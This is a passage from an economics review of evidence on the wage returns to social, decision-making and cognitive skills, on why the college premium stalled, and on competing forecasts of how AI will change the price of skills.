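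Someone one standard deviation higher on this measure of social skill earned about 10.7 per cent more an hour than otherwise similar people. The figure fell to 5.5 per cent once Deming held AFQT scores constant, and to 2.9 per cent when he also controlled for self-esteem, people's sense of control over their lives, and years of schooling. Social skill may raise pay partly through schooling, so the last figure could be too low. The return to a standard deviation of cognitive skill was much larger, at 20.6 per cent before controlling for schooling and 12.6 per cent after.

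The wage return to social skills was also higher for people with higher test scores. Before Deming controlled for schooling and the personality measures, a one-standard-deviation increase in social skills raised pay by 4.9 per cent for someone with an average AFQT score and by about 6.8 per cent for someone one standard deviation above average. With the full set of controls, the difference shrank to 1.1 percentage points and was only marginally significant. The returns to self-esteem and sense of control did not rise with test scores in this way, which suggests that the measures are not all noisy measures of the same underlying ability.

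Deming's model implies that social skill raises output by the same percentage at every level of cognitive skill, so the two are complements in dollars but not in logarithms. Complementarity in log pay is therefore a stronger result than the model predicts, and failing to find it would not refute the model.

Deming also followed people who changed occupation, which removes fixed differences between people, and found a small wage gain from moving to more socially intensive work. In the article's text, he reports that moving to an occupation 10 percentiles higher in social intensity raises wages by 3.9 per cent for the average worker and by 8.9 per cent for a worker with social skill one standard deviation above average, but the coefficients in his table imply 0.39 and 0.89 per cent. The smaller figures appear to be right, because he interprets the same scale correctly elsewhere in the article.

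Another result from the same data goes against the model, which predicts that people earn more when they move into less routine work. When Deming included routineness but not social intensity, workers earned about 1.4 per cent more after moving to an occupation 10 percentiles *more* routine. The gain was smaller for socially skilled workers, as the model implies, but that difference fell almost to zero once he added social intensity. The findings give more support to his claim that social skill pays in social jobs than to his claim that unpredictable work is the reason.

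### Two generations compared

The most direct evidence that the return has grown comes from comparing this group with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997. Deming looked at both cohorts at ages 25 to 33, which covers the late 1980s and 1990s for the older cohort and 2004 to 2012 for the younger. A one standard deviation increase in social skill was associated with 2.0 per cent higher hourly pay in the older cohort and 3.7 per cent in the younger. The associated increase in the likelihood of full-time work grew more sharply, from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

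The increase in the pay return to social skills is the less certain of the two. It is 1.7 points with a standard error of 0.8, so two standard errors either side gives a range of 0.1 to 3.3 points. The return to cognitive skills had fallen in the younger cohort but was still about four times the return to social skills.

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes Across Education Groups*, repeated the analysis for men aged 23 to 33 and found that the return to social skills rose from 1.8 to 4.4 per cent. Their study uses the same two surveys, so it is not independent evidence, but it shows that the result holds with a different sample and set of controls. Its main contribution is the finding that college-educated men received most of the increase. Those with strong social skills had also become more likely to enter socially intensive occupations,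 and the pay advantage of those jobs had grown. A rising return to social skills could therefore help explain why pay became more unequal among graduates, which the canonical model cannot explain.

The comparison between generations depends heavily on self-reports. The later survey did not ask about clubs or sports, so Deming had to leave those measures out. For the older cohort he used only the questions on shyness, one of which asked people to recall what they had been like at six. For the younger cohort he used two personality questions about being enthusiastic or reserved. If the shyness questions were less accurate than the personality questions, the return in the older cohort would look too small and the growth between the cohorts too large. The older cohort did answer the newer personality questions, as Kim and Kwon note, but only in 2014. Its members were then around fifty, and decades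 of success or failure at work could have affected how outgoing they felt.

Wages are also observable only for people who have jobs, and social skill became a stronger predictor of who was employed. If less sociable people with poor earning prospects increasingly dropped out of full-time work, the less sociable people who remained would be the better-paid ones, and the measured gap between them and sociable workers would shrink. Deming therefore argues that the measured rise in the wage return to social skill is a lower bound on the true rise. That holds if the people who dropped out would have earned less than those who stayed, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the surveys. The younger cohort's years also included the recession of 2008 and 2009. Employers with many applicants can be choosier about personality, so part of the stronger link between social skill and full-time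 work may have been temporary.

Cognitive and social skill did not complement each other in the cohort comparison either. Their interaction in log pay was close to zero in both generations. Deming attributes this to the narrower age range and the missing questions on clubs and sports. The complementarity in his earlier analysis shrank by about 30 per cent when he restricted it to ages 25 to 33, and by about half when he used only the sociability questions. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the complementarity depends partly on whether people joined clubs and teams at school, which may reflect family background and energy as well as social skill.

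### An experiment with team players

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, directly measured how well people work with others, rather than how outgoing they say they are. Their 255 participants, mostly students from a Harvard laboratory's pool, first took three tests alone. They memorised words, pictures and stories, searched for the highest value of an unknown mathematical function, and completed visual patterns like those in an IQ test. They then worked on similar problems in randomly assigned teams of three, and each person joined up to four different teams.

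Weidmann and Deming used the individual scores to predict how well each of the 343 teams would do. When a single team beats its prediction, any of its three members might be responsible. But if one person's teams keep beating their predictions as the other members change, that person is probably the cause. Weidmann and Deming call such people team players.

Someone one standard deviation higher on this index raised the team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 per cent of the effect of a similar difference in skill at the task. Team players did no better than others on the IQ test, but they scored higher on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, with a modest correlation of 0.16. In that test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the emotion.

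Extraversion had essentially no relationship with being a team player, with an estimate of −0.02. This complicates the comparison between generations, which uses extraversion to represent social skill. Outgoing people may earn more because they interview well, sell more or know more people, rather than because they make colleagues more productive. But with only 255 people, the experiment could have missed a small link.

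The evidence that team players exist is stronger than the evidence for how much they matter. Weidmann and Deming had planned to check the index against a code-breaking puzzle that 85 teams completed. Teams with higher average scores on the index did better, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Their abstract's claim that social skills matter about as much as IQ is based on a measure they built afterwards by combining the index with the eyes test. This measure predicted puzzle scores about as well as IQ did, but both estimates were only just distinguishable from zero.

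The experiment also found no evidence for the mechanism in Deming's model. In the memory task, teams could assign each member to the words, pictures or stories they remembered best, which is the kind of trade that social skill should make easier. Teams with more social skill were no better at dividing the work. Cognitive and social skill did not complement each other either. Weidmann and Deming point out that the tasks were simple and that even the best division of labour raised scores only slightly, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

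Their results suggest that team players raise other people's effort. Five per cent of teams with a strong team player finished the pattern task early, compared with 13 per cent of other teams, and teams that rushed got fewer answers right. In the memory task, people remembered more when their teammates scored higher on the eyes test, even though the teammates were studying different material and could not help them. Participants received the same fee however well they did, so encouragement could matter more than it would in a job with bonuses or promotions.

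### Decision-making

Managers, nurses and lawyers also have to decide what to do when no rule covers the situation. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, Deming (2021) found that the share of American jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6 per cent in 1960 to 34 per cent in 2018. He counted words such as "judgment", "planning" and "problem-solving" in job advertisements. Most of the increase took place within occupations, so fixed ratings such as the 1998 O*NET scores cannot capture it. The earlier advertisements came from newspapers and the later ones from the internet, where employers have room to list more requirements, so some of the growth may reflect longer advertisements. But nearly half of the growth occurred after 2007, when all the data came from online postings.

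Deming models a decision as a prediction. A worker chooses among possible actions by recalling how similar cases turned out, and loses output when the prediction is wrong. If N is the number of possible cases and n the number the worker has seen,

expected squared error = ((N − n)/n) · σ² · ρ²

Here σ² measures how much the result of an action varies with circumstances. In a routine job it is zero, so there is nothing to predict. The last term, ρ², is the expected squared correlation between whether the worker has seen a case and how that case turned out. It is larger when the worker's experience is unrepresentative, or when bias leads the worker to remember only the successes. If the worker's experience is a random sample from a very large number of cases, the whole expression is approximately σ²/n.

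| Cases the worker has seen | Error when σ² is 1 | Error when σ² is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Between the 20th and 80th case, the worker in the predictable job improves little, while the error of the worker in the unpredictable job falls by 0.15. Pay should therefore keep rising for longer in jobs that require more judgement. If cognitive skill helps people learn the right lessons from experience, it should also be worth more in these jobs, and the advantage should grow with age.

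American earnings fit this account. In 1960 full-time workers' pay peaked in their late thirties, at about 40 per cent more than people in their early twenties earned. By 2017 it peaked in their fifties, at nearly 100 per cent more. Deming estimates that the growth of decision-intensive occupations explains about half of the change since 1980. That share is probably too high, because his calculation measures the gain from the 1960 peak rather than the 1980 peak.

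Longitudinal surveys of three generations also show a rising return to decision-making. Among people aged 20 to 40, working in an occupation 10 percentiles higher in decision-making was associated with 2.2 per cent higher pay in the cohort first surveyed in the 1960s, 3.1 per cent in the 1979 cohort and 5.7 per cent in the 1997 cohort. Workers with high test scores gained most, and their advantage in these jobs widened with age. Decision-making thus clearly complements cognitive skill, a result Deming could not find for social skill in the two-generation comparison.

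Decision-making and social skills are difficult to tell apart in these data. Decision-making has a correlation of −0.69 with routineness across occupations, almost the same as that of social intensity, and the most decision-intensive occupations are all managerial. Deming's results did not change when the mathematical content of jobs was held constant, but their social content is the closer rival explanation. Managers may be paid for their judgement, their skill with people or their authority over a larger budget.

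The distinction matters for forecasts because the two models imply different threats to a worker's advantage. Machine learning can draw on far more past cases than any person can remember. Deming infers that it could have a larger effect in occupations where experience has mattered most, because experience there is valuable as data for prediction. In his account, people keep an advantage when they notice relevant circumstances that nobody has recorded.

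## Whether pay for cognitive skill has kept rising

Deming compared two American generations and found that the reward for cognitive skill shrank while the reward for social skill grew. At ages 25 to 33, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the AFQT earned 20.3 log points more an hour in the older generation and 15.1 more in the younger. The college wage premium rose over the same period.

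The two measures can move apart because a degree is a credential, and high scorers are only more likely than others to hold one. The pay gap between graduates and other workers has roughly two parts:

pay gap = return to the degree itself + (return to test scores × graduates' lead in test scores)

The first part covers what people learn at college and anything else employers reward in graduates, such as the persistence to finish a course. The premium can therefore rise while the return to test scores stays flat or falls. A flat or falling return would be hard to reconcile with the main technology accounts, which imply that cheaper computers make reasoning more valuable, because computers kept getting cheaper after 2000. Deming lists the flattening return to cognitive skill among the facts that the task framework does not fully explain.

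### Two generations of American test-takers

Castex and Dechter (2014), in *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, used the same two surveys as Deming but looked at younger workers, aged 18 to 28. They found that the effect of cognitive skill on wages was 30 to 50 per cent larger in the 1980s than in the 2000s, a fall of between a quarter and a third. The fall for men is steeper in their working paper of the same title, Castex and Dechter (2012), where each standard deviation in test score went with 7.8 per cent higher pay in the older cohort and 3.3 per cent in the younger. Among women, ten extra points on the test, or about a third of a standard deviation, went with 3.5 per cent higher pay in the older cohort and 2.2 per cent in the younger.

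They found that the part of the degree pay gap explained by test scores shrank between the cohorts, while the rest grew. The return to a bachelor's degree in the men's wage equation rose by about a tenth when they left out test scores, and by more than a third when they included them. Test scores accounted for over a quarter of the apparent return to a degree in the older cohort, but only about a twelfth in the younger.

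Lower effort on the test does not seem to explain the whole fall. The younger cohort was paid less to take it, and scores measure ability poorly when people don't try. The 1997 survey asked respondents why they had taken the test, so Castex and Dechter separated those who gave a reason such as curiosity about their results from those who wanted the money or had nothing else to do. Scores predicted wages better in the first group, but the return in the older cohort was still two to four times that in either group. The fall also remained when they compared only people who had taken the test at 16, and when they reweighted the younger cohort to match the older one in age, family background, occupation and industry.

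Scores mattered about equally for starting pay in both cohorts, but high scorers' pay pulled ahead with experience only in the older one. Castex and Dechter attribute this to slower technical change, because firms train their staff more when technology changes quickly, and able workers gain most from training. Most firms adopted computers in the 1980s and early 1990s, so workplace technology was changing less by the 2000s. Castex and Dechter also consider whether employers had become better at spotting ability when they hired, but that explanation fits less well, because scores should then have mattered more for starting pay in the younger cohort.

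### A longer tail of low scores

Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, accept that a straight line fitted to wages and scores is flatter for the younger cohort of white men, but argue that this is because the distribution of scores changed.

The slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of the slopes between each pair of neighbouring scores. The weight at score h is proportional to

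F(h) · (1 − F(h)) · (average score above h − average score at or below h)

where F(h) is the share of people who score h or less. The first two factors give most weight to the middle of the distribution. A long tail of low scorers pulls down the average below h, which enlarges the last factor and shifts weight towards low scores. Wages do not enter the weights at all. Suppose an extra test point is worth 0.2 log points of pay among low scorers and 0.7 among everyone else. If low scores carry 10 per cent of the weight, the fitted slope is 0.65. If they carry 30 per cent, it is 0.55, though the market pays exactly the same for every score.

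White men in the younger cohort had a slightly higher average score than those in the older one, but more of them scored very low. Their pay also hardly rose with scores between about the 5th and 20th percentiles, and the longer lower tail gives that range extra weight. When Hellerstein and colleagues gave both cohorts the older cohort's distribution of scores, the return to scores for white men was the same in both. For white women, the return had barely fallen, and the adjustment made the fall somewhat larger.

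| Estimate | People | Held constant | Older cohort | Younger cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castex and Dechter, working paper | Men, 18–28 | Schooling and experience | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Deming | Men and women, 25–33 | Age, background and social skill | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Deming | As above | The same, and years of schooling | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Hellerstein and colleagues | White men, 25–39 | Nothing | 20 | 14 |
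| Hellerstein and colleagues | White women, 25–39 | Nothing | 25 | 24 |

The last two columns give the extra pay, in log points, for a score about one standard deviation (30 points) higher. Estimates that hold schooling constant are lower because high scorers earn more partly by staying in education longer.

The disagreement is about how far to trust the lowest scores from 1997. Hellerstein and colleagues report that the computerised test measured low scorers imprecisely. A young man of average ability who rushed through it would get a low score but later earn an ordinary wage, and enough such men would produce the flat stretch at the bottom. But they argue that careless answers should have distorted the women's results in the same way. They also found that mathematics scores became more skewed in two other national surveys, though without the growth in very low scores.

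On either reading, the return for the younger generation was no higher than for the older one. Earlier comparisons did find a rise. Castex and Dechter cite Murnane, Willett and Levy, who attributed 38 per cent of the growth in the return to education among 24-year-olds between 1978 and 1986 to a higher return to ability. Hellerstein and colleagues cite Weinberger, who compared the wages of people who finished high school in 1972 and 1992, seven years after each group left, and found a higher return to mathematics scores in the later group. Those wages date from 1979 and 1999, while most of the wages for the NLSY's younger cohort date from after 2000. The tests differ, so the results cannot be combined into a single series, but they are compatible with a return that rose until about 2000 and then stalled or fell.

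### Swedish conscripts

Sweden has better data, because until about 2000 almost every young man took the same tests for military service at 18 or 19. *The rising return to non-cognitive skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2018) matched the results to official wage records for men aged 38 to 42 in each year from 1992 to 2013. The cognitive tests covered reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each conscript for 25 minutes and rated his ability to work with others and to lead.

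In the private sector, the return to a standard deviation of non-cognitive skill roughly doubled, from about 7 to 14 per cent. The published article, *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), describes the return to cognitive skill as fairly stable, with a modest decline in the 2000s. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of these men's pay widened by 9.3 log points between 1995 and 2010. The rising return to non-cognitive skill accounts for 4.0 of those points, while changes in the return to cognitive skill narrowed the gap by 1.9 points.

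These men were in mid-career, so their pay does not depend on how easily young people found a first job, and the tests did not change format between generations. The timing also matches the American evidence, although wage inequality is much lower in Sweden. But Edin and colleagues rescaled the scores to have the same spread in every birth cohort, so a change in the spread of true ability would also have changed the estimated return. This is a version of the problem that Hellerstein and colleagues raise.

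A single cognitive score can also hide opposite trends. In *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues separated two of the Swedish tests and found that the return to logical reasoning had risen relative to the return to vocabulary knowledge. The American data do not clearly show such a split. In Castex and Dechter's working paper, the returns to men's mathematics and verbal scores both fell by more than half.

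### The argument that demand for cognitive work peaked around 2000

In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016), Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argue that demand for cognitive work boomed while firms were installing information technology, then fell around 2000 because the technology had matured.

In their account, managers, engineers and analysts build the systems and working methods that make a new technology useful. These systems and methods are a kind of capital that lasts for years but gradually wears out. While firms are expanding this stock, they need people both to add to it and to replace what wears out. Once they have as much as they want, they need people only for the replacement work.

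Suppose that a tenth of the stock wears out each year, and that a new technology doubles the stock firms want from 100 to 200. They reach 200 in five years by adding a net 20 a year.

| | Stock at start of year | Replacement | Expansion | Cognitive work needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First year of the boom | 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Fifth year of the boom | 180 | 18 | 20 | 38 |
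| After the boom | 200 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Demand for cognitive work falls by almost half when the boom ends, even though firms have twice as many systems as before and all the technology still works. Demand then settles above its starting point.

Less skilled workers also lose. Graduates who can't find analytical or managerial work take less skilled jobs, and employers often prefer them to less educated applicants. Some of those applicants move to even less skilled jobs, and others leave the workforce. Pay therefore came under pressure for both graduates and less educated workers, which helps to explain how the college premium could hold up while demand for cognitive work weakened.

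O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026), in *Working in an Immaterial World*, report that Beaudry, Green and Sand tie the decline to a fall in information technology and software investment after 2000, which worsened after the financial crisis. O'Mahony and colleagues' own figures fit this explanation poorly. In data for the United States, Britain and six other European countries, information technology supplied a steadily growing share of capital services from 1995 to 2019, whereas in the example above the stock stops growing when the boom ends. The contribution of research and design did shrink in the United States, though.

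Edin and colleagues mention two other possible causes. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue that computers can now do some of the work that cognitively skilled people used to do. Cheaper communication also lets firms send such work to skilled people abroad. The Swedish results give some support to these explanations, because investment in information technology and offshoring both raised the return to non-cognitive skill relative to cognitive skill. If information technology mainly created demand for analytical work, heavier investment should have had the opposite effect.

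### Slower demand for graduates in the United States

Bengali and colleagues asked whether the American college premium stalled because graduates became plentiful or because demand for them slowed. They fitted the canonical model to 1961 to 2023, dividing workers at each level of education into 16 groups by age and sex, since women now do about half of college-educated work. Fitting the early and late years separately gives quite different results:

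| | 1961–1996 | 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the relative supply of graduates | −0.399 | −0.168 |
| Implied elasticity of substitution | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Yearly rise in the premium if relative supply is constant, log points | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Implied yearly growth in relative demand, log points | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The last row is the yearly rise multiplied by the elasticity, following the premium equation. By this calculation, demand for graduates still grew after 1996, at three-fifths of its earlier pace, but this growth raised the premium less because employers could substitute between graduates and other workers more easily. If the early model had continued to hold, the premium in 2023 would have been about 25 log points higher than it was.

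Their preferred version, which lets both the elasticity and the pace of demand change gradually, gives a more pessimistic result, with changes in demand starting to push the premium down from about 2010. Online job advertisements offer some support for this, because ads asking for a degree have become scarcer since 2010 relative to ads asking for a high school diploma.

The evidence that something changed is stronger than the evidence for how the change divides between supply and demand. Two standard errors either side of the later supply coefficient allow an elasticity of substitution from about 3 to nearly 40. By the end of the period, the preferred model also implies that extra graduates raise the premium, a result on which Bengali and colleagues place little weight. They count easier substitution as a change in demand, but the decline that Beaudry, Green and Sand describe might produce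 it, because graduates will look like closer substitutes for other workers if they increasingly do the same jobs.

### Technologies that need fewer graduates as they age

In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) start from the idea that educated workers learn new technologies faster than others. As a technology ages, firms standardise it and other workers learn to use it, so the advantage fades. In this account, the college premium depends on how many of the technologies in use are new.

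In the simplest version of their model, the premium equation is the canonical one, but demand D has a definite content:

D = ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is the average skill intensity of all the technologies in use, weighted by their share of the market. Suppose, for illustration, that the skill intensity is 0.57 for new technologies and 0.34 for old ones. If a fifth of the technologies in use are new, a is 0.386. If a burst of invention raises the new ones to half, a becomes 0.455 and D rises by 28 log points. With an elasticity of 1.4, the premium rises by about 20 log points. It falls back as the new technologies age, even if nothing else changes. A permanently faster pace of invention has no permanent effect either, because after some decades there are proportionally more old technologies too.

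*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, reports that Hassan and colleagues traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. When a technology is new, 57 per cent of the jobs that involve it require a degree, compared with 34 per cent when it is 80 years old. Inventors created 25 to 30 technologies a year before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. A model using these figures as illustrative values produces a 32 per cent rise in the college premium that begins to reverse in the 2010s.

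That is a large effect, but it leaves much of the growth in demand unexplained. In an earlier version, *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), Hassan and colleagues estimated that demand for graduates grew by 105 log points since 1980, and that the faster pace of invention accounted for a quarter of this. They left the rest as a residual, as in the canonical model. They also calculated that if the pace of invention does not change again, the premium will be only halfway back to its long-run level by 2080.

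The account explains where and for whom the premium rose better than a plain time trend does. New technologies reach dense cities first, and between 1980 and 2005 the premium rose 8.7 log points more in cities than in rural areas. The model reproduces 6.2 of those points. Younger workers learn faster, so their premium should rise first, as it did.

In a companion study, also described in the NBER digest, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller examined new kinds of work instead of new technologies. They identified job titles that first appeared in the Census Bureau's list of occupations and compared the pay of people holding them from 2011 to 2023 with that of similar people in the same industry, county and broad occupation. Titles that first appeared between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more. Titles from the 1970s paid slightly less than older work. The premium was about four times as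 large for new work connected with a technology as for other new work.

Both studies infer how technologies or job titles change with age partly by comparing old and new ones at one time. The published chart of technologies uses advertisements from 2011 to 2023, so it compares recent inventions with those of the 1940s and doesn't follow any of them for 80 years. Inventions of the 1940s may always have needed fewer graduates, if only because there were few to hire, and job titles from the 1970s may never have paid much. Evidence on the same technologies over several decades would be stronger.

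If able people gain most when there is something new to learn, their advantage should shrink when fewer new technologies arrive. This fits Castex and Dechter's finding that test scores stopped predicting wage growth.

### Changes in the workers themselves

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the premium mainly to changes in how much effective labour workers supply, and less to technology. They estimate that technology shifted demand towards graduates, and that this shift accelerated sharply in the 1980s. But they also estimate that the relative price of graduate labour stayed almost unchanged from 1940, because more people went to college and trained at work.

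The estimates of how workers' human capital has changed are based on how men's pay rises over their working lives. Recent cohorts appear to have started work with less human capital and to have learned less on the job. After 2000 the quality of graduates stagnated while that of other workers fell faster, so the graduate pay premium stayed high without any rise in what employers paid for skill. If schooling and skill prices had not adjusted over the decades, graduates in 2020 would have earned 3 to 3.5 times as much as other workers, instead of 1.9 times.

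The test scores partly support this. The longer tail of low scores among people born in the early 1980s would be expected if the least educated were entering work with weaker skills. But average scores among white men and women rose slightly between the two cohorts, which does not fit a general decline. Fonseca and colleagues also count anyone with some college as college-educated. That group takes in a growing share of each generation, which alone will change its quality.

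### More graduates in Europe

The graduate premium has fallen in most of the European countries that O'Mahony and colleagues studied. Averaged over all eight countries, it dropped from 54 log points (72 per cent) in 2000 to 40 log points (about 50 per cent) in 2019.

| Average graduate premium, log points | 1995–2005 | 2006–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 70 | 46 |
| Italy | 60 | 38 |
| Germany | 56 | 56 |
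| United States | 54 | 56 |
| Britain | 53 | 49 |
| France | 45 | 37 |
| Spain | 42 | 39 |
| Finland | 36 | 35 |

O'Mahony and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the growing supply of graduates, whose share of employment rose from just under 25 per cent in 1995 to nearly 40 per cent in 2019. Industries that relied more on information technology still paid graduates a higher premium, so technology continued to favour them, but not by enough to offset their growing numbers.

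How much demand for graduates must have grown depends on the elasticity. The rise in graduates' share increased their supply relative to other workers by about 69 log points. If demand had not changed, this would have lowered the premium by about 35 log points with an elasticity of 2, and by about 12 with an elasticity of 6. The premium has actually fallen by 14 log points since 2000. With the lower elasticity, demand for graduates must have kept growing strongly. With the higher one, which Bengali and colleagues estimate for recent American data, it hardly grew at all. The European figures therefore don't contradict the American evidence of slower growth in demand, although O'Mahony and colleagues interpret them differently.

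Britain is a difficult case for the supply explanation. O'Mahony and colleagues cite a study by Blundell and colleagues, who found no clear negative relationship there between the number of graduates and their wage premium. They suggest that British firms responded to the supply of graduates by giving staff more autonomy, which made graduates more useful. The European series also combines different releases of the database, because the current release divides workers by education only from 2008. Some of the fall in the mid-2000s could come from this change of source.

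### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from giving the same test at the same age to several generations and recording their pay into middle age. Sweden came close with its draft tests, until the draft stopped reaching most young men. The American government plans a new youth survey. If its members take a test comparable with the AFQT, economists could check whether the return to skill has risen or fallen in each part of the score range, instead of relying on one fitted line. The Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tests adults' literacy and numeracy in many countries. Its first round began in 2011 and its second took place in 2022 and 2023. Comparing the rounds can show whether the return has changed recently, but not whether it peaked around 2000. The survey also tests people who are already working,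 so a demanding job may have raised their scores.

Estimating the elasticity from episodes like the Vietnam War surge in enrolment, both before and after 2000, would narrow the dispute over supply and demand.

The explanations also lead to different predictions. If supply is the main cause, the premium should recover in countries where the number of graduates stops growing, whatever happens to technology. If Beaudry, Green and Sand are right, the return to cognitive skill should rise during the next large wave of business investment and fall once firms have installed the new systems. Hassan and colleagues' model implies that, without a new burst of invention, the premium should narrow first among young workers and in the largest cities, where it first widened.

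## Four forecasts of what AI will do to the price of skills

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on pay build on one of the explanations of how computers affected it. Some expect AI to extend skill bias, because able and well-trained people use it best. Others expect it to lower the price of expert knowledge and so narrow the college wage premium. Deming's work suggests that value will move to social skill and judgement. Economists who analyse jobs as sets of tasks do not expect pay to move in a single direction, because the result in each occupation depends on which of its tasks AI takes over.

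### AI as another skill-biased technology

The simplest forecast is that AI will raise employers' demand for educated people, as computers did. Katz traces the growth of that demand back to about 1820.

Educated workers have usually learned new technologies faster than others, so a burst of AI inventions would raise the premium in Hassan and colleagues' model. AI may also be most useful to people who already know the subject. A lawyer can spot errors in a contract drafted by AI and may check five drafts in the time it once took to write one, while someone without legal training can't safely use the drafts. In the canonical model, AI would then raise a/b, the productivity of graduates relative to other workers. If a/b rises by 20 log points and the elasticity of substitution is 1.4, the premium rises by (1 − 1/1.4) × 20, or 5.7 log points.

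Supporters can point to the extra pay that employers advertise for AI skills. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, analysed more than 53 million American job advertisements from 2020 to 2024. They compared advertisements that listed the same number of skills and were for the same detailed occupation, industry, county and year. Advertised pay was about 9 per cent higher where employers wanted skills in building AI tools, and about 4 per cent higher where they wanted skills in using AI tools. The estimated premium for any skill that was rare before 2012 is 4.4 per cent, so the ability to use AI seems to pay no better than other new skills. New skills paid more in managerial and professional jobs (about 6 per cent) than in clerical and elementary ones (about 2 per cent), which is consistent with skill bias.

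Other estimates are larger. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) cites one of about 23 per cent, more than the premium for a master's degree. In its own data on ten million American vacancies from 2018 to 2025, the premium grew most at small and medium-sized firms.

Advertised pay is a misleading measure, however. Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, studied about 821,000 advertisements by Chinese listed firms and their affiliates. Before any correction, AI skills went with about 30 to 55 per cent higher pay (26 to 44 log points), depending on how Xiang treated extreme salaries. The advertisements give a salary range, and Xiang used its midpoint. Ranges for AI jobs were twice as wide as for other jobs, at 11,676 yuan a month compared with 5,750. When Xiang compared only advertisements with similarly wide ranges, the premium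 fell to 1.1 per cent. Xiang concludes that midpoints greatly overstate what firms pay for AI skills.

The corrected figure is probably too low. Xiang measured width in yuan, and better-paid jobs have wider ranges in yuan even when the percentage range is the same. A range of 20 per cent either side of the midpoint is 4,000 yuan wide for a job paying 10,000 and 12,000 yuan wide for one paying 30,000. Comparing jobs with equally wide ranges therefore removes much of any pay difference, whatever its cause. The same correction cut the premium for programming from 30.2 log points to 2.1. AI jobs also paid 40.6 log points more at the bottom of the advertised range, a figure that a wide range cannot inflate. When Xiang sorted the advertisements into four bands by width, the premium within each band was 11 to 16 log points, which is a more believable lower limit.

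Xiang's uncorrected yearly estimates of the AI premium peaked at around 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019 and fell to about 25 per cent by 2022 and 2023. Xiang attributes the fall to growing numbers of science and engineering graduates. If that is right, the AI premium is a small example of the race between education and technology, in which knowing how to use a new tool pays well only until enough people learn it.

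These figures are weak evidence about the price of general ability or schooling. According to Castaneda and colleagues, only about 1 per cent of workers have specialised AI skills, and firms may pay them well while AI lowers the value of what other graduates know. Experiments that give AI to only some workers test more directly whether able people use it best.

### AI as a supply of cheap expertise

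The best-known case that AI could narrow pay gaps is *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) by David Autor, one of the economists behind the task model. It starts from the idea that expertise earns a premium only when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both make quick decisions to prevent collisions. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because controllers need years of training while most adults could be crossing guards.

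Computers made information easy to get, which raised the value of doctors, lawyers and managers who could act on it. Autor argues that AI can also supply part of the judgement needed to use it, because AI learns from examples instead of following written rules. With its guidance, people with some relevant training could make decisions now left to elite experts. Services such as health care and legal advice would become cheaper, and more people without elite credentials would do well-paid work.

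His main example predates modern AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with a master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. Electronic medical records helped them make good decisions, but the occupation also needed new training programmes, a certification system and a long political fight with the American Medical Association. AI may therefore be slow to lower the price of expertise in occupations that require a licence.

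Autor doesn't expect untrained people to do expert work. An electrician can learn an unfamiliar job from an online video, while an amateur who follows the same video risks a fire. He calls his thesis "not a forecast" but a claim about what is possible if firms and governments use AI well.

#### Machine labour in the canonical model

The canonical model gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose that AI does some of the work of college graduates, and let M be the amount of graduate labour that would otherwise have done it. The premium equation becomes

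ln(college wage / high school wage) = (1/σ) · [D − ln((C + M)/H)]

If M is 10 per cent of C, the relative supply of college labour rises by ln(1.1), or 9.5 log points. With an elasticity of 1.4, the premium falls by 9.5/1.4, or about 7 log points. That would undo more than half of the premium's 1980s rise in EPI's series. With an elasticity of 6, which Bengali and colleagues estimate for recent decades, the premium falls by 1.6 log points.

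The calculation assumes that AI does only graduates' work. If AI also added 10 per cent to high school labour, by handling customer calls and filling in forms, the premium would not change. If it added more to high school labour than to college labour, the premium would rise.

It also assumes that demand, D, stays the same. If AI makes graduates x log points more productive relative to other workers and adds y log points of machine labour to theirs,

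change in premium = (1 − 1/σ) · x − y/σ

To keep the premium from falling, graduates' relative productivity has to rise 2.5 times as much as their effective supply if the elasticity is 1.4, but only a fifth as much if it is 6. The disputed elasticity matters this much because easier substitution between graduates and other workers weakens the effect of machine labour and strengthens the effect of productivity. A lower premium could also put people off college. If that cut C by a tenth, graduate labour would return to its original level.

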